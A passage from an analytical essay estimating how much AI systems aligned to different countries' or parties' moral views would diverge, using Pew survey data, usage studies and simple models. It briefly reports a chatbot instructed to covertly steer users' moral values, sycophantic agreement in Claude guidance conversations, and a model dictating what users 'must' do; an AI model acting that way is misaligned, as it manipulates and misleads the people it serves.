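If each model acted on its most common answer, faithful models would disagree about both acts. At 0.55 they would disagree only about homosexuality, and at 0.42 they would disagree about neither, even though a gap of 38 points would remain. Narrowing a gap only partly can therefore leave the models with the same most common answer.

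Errors, by contrast, add disagreement that doesn't reflect any population's views, as when a model misjudges dilemmas in Hindi or changes its answer because someone reworded the question. On acts that nearly everyone condemns, today's systems could differ more than systems that represented their publics accurately. But the leading models agree so closely, at least in English, that their shared default probably matters more than these errors on contested questions.

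Few researchers have tried to build AI systems that faithfully reflect the values of a particular public. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Most focused on technical methods and safety, comparatively few dealt with the values of whole populations, and many didn't clearly define which population the system should serve. For now, surveys of people are a better guide than tests of models to how much faithful systems would differ from one another.

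## An estimate of how far AI systems serving different populations would diverge

The developers of an AI system that serves a population must choose a rule for combining people's conflicting opinions into one reply. The simplest rule is to follow the majority, treating an act as wrong if more than half the population calls it wrong. The system could instead present views in proportion. Since 61 percent of Kenyans condemn gambling, its answer to a Kenyan's question about gambling would give 61 percent of the weight to the case against it. Or the system could defer to each user, so that a Kenyan who sees nothing wrong with gambling would get help that treats it as acceptable. Two systems that diverge widely under majority rule may hardly differ if they defer to users.

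### Following the majority on nine acts

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries has the figures needed to apply the majority rule, under which a system condemns an act if over half of a country's people call it unacceptable and permits it otherwise. Germany's system would condemn only affairs, while Nigeria's would condemn everything except contraception, so the two would differ on seven of the nine acts. The American system would condemn affairs and pornography, so it would differ from Nigeria's on six acts and from Germany's on one. Sweden's and Japan's would both condemn only affairs and marijuana use, so they would agree on all nine.

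Nigeria and Germany are an extreme pair. Across all 300 pairs of countries in the Pew Research Center table, the majorities take opposite sides in 32 percent of comparisons, or slightly under three acts in nine. (Pew didn't ask Indians about pornography, so India's pairs have eight acts.) No pair disagrees on more than seven acts, and 32 pairs agree on every act that Pew asked about in both countries. Majorities in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain condemn only affairs. Majorities in Kenya, Indonesia and Turkey condemn everything except divorce and contraception.

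More pairs of countries have opposing majorities on marijuana than on any other act. Majorities condemn it in 14 countries but not in the other 11, which makes 14 × 11 = 154 opposed pairs. Opinion on homosexuality ranges more widely, but it produces only 114 opposed pairs because majorities condemn it in just six countries.

Some of these verdicts could easily have gone the other way. The American verdict on pornography rests on a majority of 52 percent, and France's verdict on marijuana and Turkey's on abortion each rest on 51 percent. If the American figure had been 49 percent, the American and German systems would have agreed on all nine acts, and the American and Nigerian systems would have disagreed on seven. The results also depend on the chosen threshold. If systems condemned an act only when two thirds of the population did, Germany's would condemn none of the nine, and Sweden's and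 Japan's would disagree on two.

Under the same rule, the two American parties' systems would differ on three of the nine acts, while the American and German systems would differ on only one. The average gaps in opinion are nearly equal, at 19 points between Republicans and Democrats and 20 between Americans and Germans, over the eight acts for which the earlier table has party percentages (all but marijuana). The parties' systems would differ more often because the parties' percentages more often fall on opposite sides of 50. A single system for the whole United States would match the Democratic majority on abortion and homosexuality and the Republican majority on pornography.

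### Presenting views in proportion, or deferring to the user

If each system weights condemnation by the share of its population that condemns the act, the difference between two systems' answers equals the gap between their populations. Their average divergence is then the average gap across the nine acts. If each system instead defers to the individual user, the chance that two people from different groups get different verdicts is p + q − 2pq (the formula from the worked example near the beginning), where p and q are the shares of each group that condemn the act.

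| | Majority rule: acts with opposite verdicts | Proportional rule: average gap | Deference: two users from different groups get different verdicts | Deference: two users from the same group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Nigeria | 7 of 9 (78%) | 54 points | 62% | 30% |
| United States and Nigeria | 6 of 9 (67%) | 39 points | 52% | 35% |
| United States and Germany | 1 of 9 (11%) | 18 points | 36% | 31% |
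| Sweden and Japan | 0 of 9 | 10 points | 28% | 27% |
| Republicans and Democrats | 3 of 9 (33%) | 19 points (8 acts) | 38% (8 acts) | 32% (8 acts) |

The proportional rule narrows the largest differences between systems and widens the smallest. The systems for Germany and Nigeria go from giving opposite verdicts on 78 percent of acts to differing by an average of 54 points, while those for Sweden and Japan go from perfect agreement to a difference of 10 points. The systems for the average pair of countries differ by about 22 points.

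The figures for deference mean something different, because the two systems would follow the same policy. A Nigerian who accepts divorce would get the same answer from the German system as from the Nigerian one. People would get different answers only because they hold different views, and in Sweden and Japan, two compatriots would get different answers nearly as often as two people from different countries.

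Deference also avoids overruling large minorities. A system that followed the majority would contradict an average of 26 percent of Nigerians and 19 percent of Germans across the nine acts. On divorce and alcohol, it would contradict more than 40 percent of Nigerians.

To defer to people, a system has to know what they think. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, propose using a 57-item questionnaire to find out. They argue that fitting a model to a group risks stereotyping its members, so they fit it to the individual. Each person's answers give a score for each of 19 values, and a positive score means the person cares about that value more than about the others on average. For each request, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each value's score by its relevance and uses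 the two values with the highest products to guide its reply. Suppose someone who scores 0.8 on tradition, 0.3 on achievement and −0.4 on security asks about a job far from home. If the relevance ratings for these values are 0.5, 1 and 1, the products are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, so tradition and achievement guide the advice.

They tried this on 152 varied profiles from an American sample of 959 people, using 1,501 invented scenarios in which two values conflict. The replies reflected people's values better than replies from a model given only their age, gender, ethnicity and politics. This fits the low intraclass correlations for abstract values, since group membership is a poor predictor of what one member cares about. But the profiles contain values, and a person's values don't determine whether they think divorce is wrong.

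Deference is also less stable than it appears in the table, because conversations can change what users think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports this effect from a chatbot instructed to be respectful, end each round with a question and never reveal which way it was guiding the user. If a system changes a person's values and then defers to the new ones, it isn't serving the views that person started with.

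Current models already lean toward the user's side in some moral conversations, but this comes from sycophancy, which is a worse reason than respect for the user's values. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified 9 percent of personal guidance conversations as sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed too readily or praised too much. The share was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Sycophancy often means accepting a one-sided account of the facts, such as what a partner did, and respecting someone's values doesn't require that.

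### How often do people ask about such things?

The nine acts are a tiny part of what people ask chatbots about. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses of ChatGPT, and that 7.8 percent of messages in the second quarter of 2026 concerned images and other media. Usage studies sort requests into broad topics like these, so the share that touches on a contested act can only be estimated indirectly.

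One comes from Anthropic's study, which started from a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. After keeping only one conversation per user, about 639,000 remained, and in 6 percent of these someone wanted to know what to do in their own life. Health, careers and money made up 64 percent of that guidance and relationships another 12. Legal questions, parenting, personal development, ethics and spirituality shared the remaining 24 percent with a few that fitted nowhere. If every conversation about relationships or one of the smaller topics touched a contested act, the share of all conversations would be

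0.06 × (0.12 + 0.24) ≈ 2.2 percent.

That is too high for personal guidance, since most questions about parenting or a lease have nothing to do with Pew's list. But the study left out requests for general information and opinions, so a student's essay on abortion wouldn't count. The two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and 2 percent seems a reasonable working figure.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's data suggest less. In 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 0.9 percent sought personal advice, and a quarter of those contained a conflict between values. That is about 0.2 percent of all the requests, and some of the conflicts were presumably between values like ambition and security, where people can disagree without calling each other immoral. WildChat users also make more casual and creative requests than Claude users do.

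Politics comes up more often than this, but people seldom express a position. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent, using a definition broad enough to include help with a benefits form. Users expressed a position in 11.6 percent of the political conversations, or about 0.45 percent of all conversations.

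Now suppose that 2 percent of requests touch acts like Pew's, and that two systems reach opposite verdicts on six of nine, as the American and Nigerian ones would. Then

0.02 × 6/9 ≈ 1.3 percent

of their answers would differ. The other 98.7 percent would concern matters such as spreadsheets and sore knees, or acts on which the two majorities agree.

This calculation gives the nine acts equal weight, but users will ask about some more than others. The American and Nigerian majorities agree about affairs, pornography and contraception. If those three made up 60 percent of the requests about the nine acts, only 0.8 percent of all answers would differ. The calculation also assumes that a different verdict always changes the reply, but often it wouldn't, as with the parent who wanted help explaining the family's beliefs on being gay. If the verdict changed the reply half the time, the share of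 answers that differ would fall from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

People in different countries also ask AI systems about different things. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Religion was a recognisable theme in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. The participants were online gig workers, two thirds of them men, so they don't represent their countries as a whole. Still, the results suggest that a system serving Nigerians would get religious questions more often than one serving Brazilians, regardless of how each would answer them.

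Moral questions also come up in conversations that a classifier would not label as ethics. One Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Over about three years, the share of conversations in which users express feelings or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in all four countries. Nearly all of those that a researcher read closely also contained a request. The 2 percent could therefore rise.

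It would certainly be higher for a system built around one moral tradition. Ansari, an assistant that draws its answers from Islamic sources, had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. *Ansari* (2026) sorts a sample of 10,000 into five categories, one of which covers religious rulings, what is permitted or forbidden, and ethics in modern life. People probably choose such a system partly because they want its verdicts.

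### Why frequency is a poor guide to stakes

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT messages is a large number. By OpenAI's count, users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 1.3 percent of that is about 240 million.

More importantly, some requests matter much more than others. Suppose that 98 of 100 requests have a weight of 1 each, and the other two, about whether to end a marriage or a pregnancy, have a weight of 100 each. Those two then carry 200 of the 298 units of weight, or 67 percent. These weights are invented, but any plausible weights would give the two requests far more than 2 percent of the total.

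Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 in a project described by Anthropic (2026). In over half of them, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, although prior research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The lab didn't measure how many of these tasks involved a moral disagreement, and consequential work, such as a contract, may not involve one.

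Users also tend to follow moral advice from a chatbot. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment in which users followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues think advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a system's verdict matters even when its argument is weak, and two systems with opposite verdicts could lead similar people to opposite judgments.

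Counting answers also misses influence that builds up over a long conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which users repeatedly asked a model whether their spending, dating or drug use was okay. The model told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards. One such conversation could affect someone's life more than a thousand requests to fix a spreadsheet.

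### Different advice and opposing action

Two AI systems can give a German and a Nigerian opposite advice about divorce without conflicting, because the outcome of one marriage doesn't prevent the outcome of the other. The systems conflict only when they pursue incompatible outcomes for the same thing, such as a law, a budget or a child whose parents disagree.

The chance of conflict therefore depends on how much two populations share as well as on how often their verdicts differ. If 1 percent of morally contested tasks for the German and Nigerian systems involve something both are trying to influence, such as the wording of a treaty, then opposite verdicts on seven of nine acts would lead them to clash in 0.01 × 7/9, or 0.8 percent, of those tasks. Republicans and Democrats live under the same federal laws and often send their children to the same schools, so the share for their systems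 should be higher. If it is 20 percent, opposite verdicts on only three of the nine acts would lead them to clash in 0.2 × 3/9, or 6.7 percent. Both shares are made up, but systems for two parties in one country could easily conflict more often than systems for two countries that agree about much less.

Answers to Pew's question are also a better guide to what AI systems would advise than to what they would do, since someone can disapprove of drinking without wanting to close the bars. On abortion, though, the American parties are about as divided over whether it should be legal as over whether it is moral, so systems serving them would probably push for opposite laws.

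Deference doesn't solve this problem, because a single system that deferred to every American would draft one letter demanding an abortion ban and another opposing it, and so work against itself. Most political requests are less contentious, since Zu found that people want information, drafts and help with documents far more often than argument. But after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while those from other countries showed no comparable change. The overall amount of political use stayed about the same.

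Systems can also come into conflict without any moral disagreement. Two systems might both hold that a government should put its own fishermen first, and therefore try to claim the same fishing ground. Moral surveys would show perfect agreement between their populations. Some systems that do disagree might still reach a settlement, if each population cared most about a different issue and its system could give way on the other. Whether such bargains exist depends on how strongly people hold their views, which Pew didn't measure.

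### Cases that nobody has polled

All these estimates concern familiar acts. AI systems may also have to make choices that no society has faced, and the writer Scott Alexander expects moral views to diverge much further on those. His argument in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts from the statistical fact that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are.

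Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in pain. Those cases fit several definitions, so two people can learn different ones without noticing until someone asks them whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. He thinks we learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but following their principles to the limit would produce completely different worlds. A utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and a believer might fill it with hymns. He compares the theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and end at opposite sides of the map.

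A simple model shows how the disagreement could grow. Let two systems each give every option a score, and let r be the correlation between their scores. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that the systems rank two random options in opposite orders is

arccos(r) ÷ π.

At a correlation of 0.95, the two systems disagree on about 10 percent of pairs. They disagree on about half at a correlation of zero and about two thirds at −0.5.

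In this model, extreme options alone aren't enough to cause serious conflict. With a correlation of 0.9, the option that one system ranks best out of 1,000 would on average be 2.9 standard deviations above average by the other's standards, compared with 3.2 for the other's own favourite, so each system would rate the other's choice almost as highly as its own. Serious conflict requires the correlation itself to break down. Alexander seems to recognise this, since he doubts that "tails" is the right metaphor, because a believer would see a universe of blissful rats as an abomination rather than a second choice.

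In reply to the essay, one reader suggests staying within the range of cases that ordinary morality can handle and extending it gradually, as people have done in the past. Two systems that followed this advice would diverge little, because they would avoid the choices on which they disagree. Another reader doubts that people can stay within that range, since each new technology makes additional unusual choices possible. Factory farming is already one such choice. Staying within the range would also require everyone with a powerful system to agree to do so.

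A more formal reply is to consult several moral theories at once. Scale their scores so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choose the option whose worst score is highest:

choose the option a that maximises the smallest of U₁(a), U₂(a), …, Uₙ(a).

Suppose one option scores 100 on one theory and −80 on another, a second option scores −80 and 100, and a third scores 20 on both. The rule picks the third. Two systems that used the same theories would therefore make the same choice, even if their populations favoured different theories. But a system serving Nigerians and one serving Swedes would probably start from different lists of theories. Also, a single theory on which nearly every option is terrible could block every choice.

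A third reader asks why people are horrified by the extreme conclusions if they have no moral system that covers such cases. Another answers that an instinctive reaction isn't the same as a considered judgment. Either way, the horror is a fairly good sign for agreement between the systems, because a system that served its public faithfully would have to respect it. For example, if Swedes and Nigerians are both horrified by the idea of a universe of blissful rats, neither population's system should create one.

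People differ in how far they will follow a principle before they reject what it implies. *The train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the writer Sam Atis, who accepts some notorious implications of utilitarianism but rejects others. One of the harder cases is a button with a 51 percent chance of doubling all the good in existence and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies the expected total by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises it should keep pressing. After ten presses, the chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Two systems could share the principle of doing the most good and agree on every everyday request, yet disagree about pressing this button because only one of them has a rule about when to stop.

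Surveys give some idea of how far populations differ on the moral standing of animals and nature. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries. Participants placed 30 entities, from relatives and foreigners to villains, animals and plants, in one of three circles of moral concern or outside them all. Each entity scored from 3 for the inner circle to 0 for outside, so totals could range from 0 to 90. The average total was 46, with a standard deviation of 13.

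Only about 4 percent of the variation in the size of students' moral circles lay between countries, compared with 31 percent in an earlier study of questions about sexuality. Students from different countries would typically differ only 2 percent more than students from the same country. This suggests that the size of people's moral circles depends little on nationality, although these students, whose average age was 22, may be more alike across countries than their parents are.

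The total score also doesn't show which entities people care about. One student could place foreigners in the inner circle and animals outside, another could do the reverse, and both could get the same score. Kirkland and colleagues cite research in which some people valued nature above human outsiders while others valued human outsiders above nature. For a system that has to decide whether to dam a river, that ranking matters more than the total.

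The survey had no questions about people in the distant future or about digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might be conscious. Small differences in how much weight these groups get could matter enormously, because the groups might be very large. If one system gives a digital mind no weight and another gives it a thousandth of a person's, they will rarely disagree about a choice that affects one digital mind. But if the choice affects a billion, the second system will give it as much weight as a choice affecting a million people. Two populations that had barely thought about the subject might answer a poll almost identically, and their systems could still act very differently.

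### A range for present-day requests

For familiar acts, the next table estimates divergence by multiplying the share of requests that involve a contested act by how often the two majorities disagree about it. The 0.2 percent share comes from the value conflicts in WildChat, and the 2 percent share comes from Anthropic's smaller topics. The 6 percent share would be right only if contested acts came up as often as all requests for personal guidance do now.

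| Share of requests that touch a contested act | United States and Germany | Average pair of countries | Germany and Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% of answers differ | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 6% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

AI systems serving an average pair of countries would differ in 0.1 to 2 percent of their answers, and those serving the most distant pair in up to about 5 percent. Systems serving the two American parties would differ in about 0.7 percent of answers if 2 percent of requests concerned contested acts. If systems presented views in proportion, the middle figure for an average pair of countries would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4 percent, and if they deferred to users, it would fall to zero for any given user whose views they knew.

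These figures assume that Pew's nine acts are typical of the contested acts people ask about. If they aren't, the true figures could be higher or lower. The figures also assume that a difference in verdict always changes the reply, and that each system adopts its population's factual and religious beliefs along with its values. Relaxing either of these last two assumptions would probably lower the figures. They would rise if moral and emotional conversations became more common, or if people chose AI systems for the systems' ethics. The range excludes choices about digital minds or a remade world, because there is no count of such requests and no poll of people's verdicts on them.
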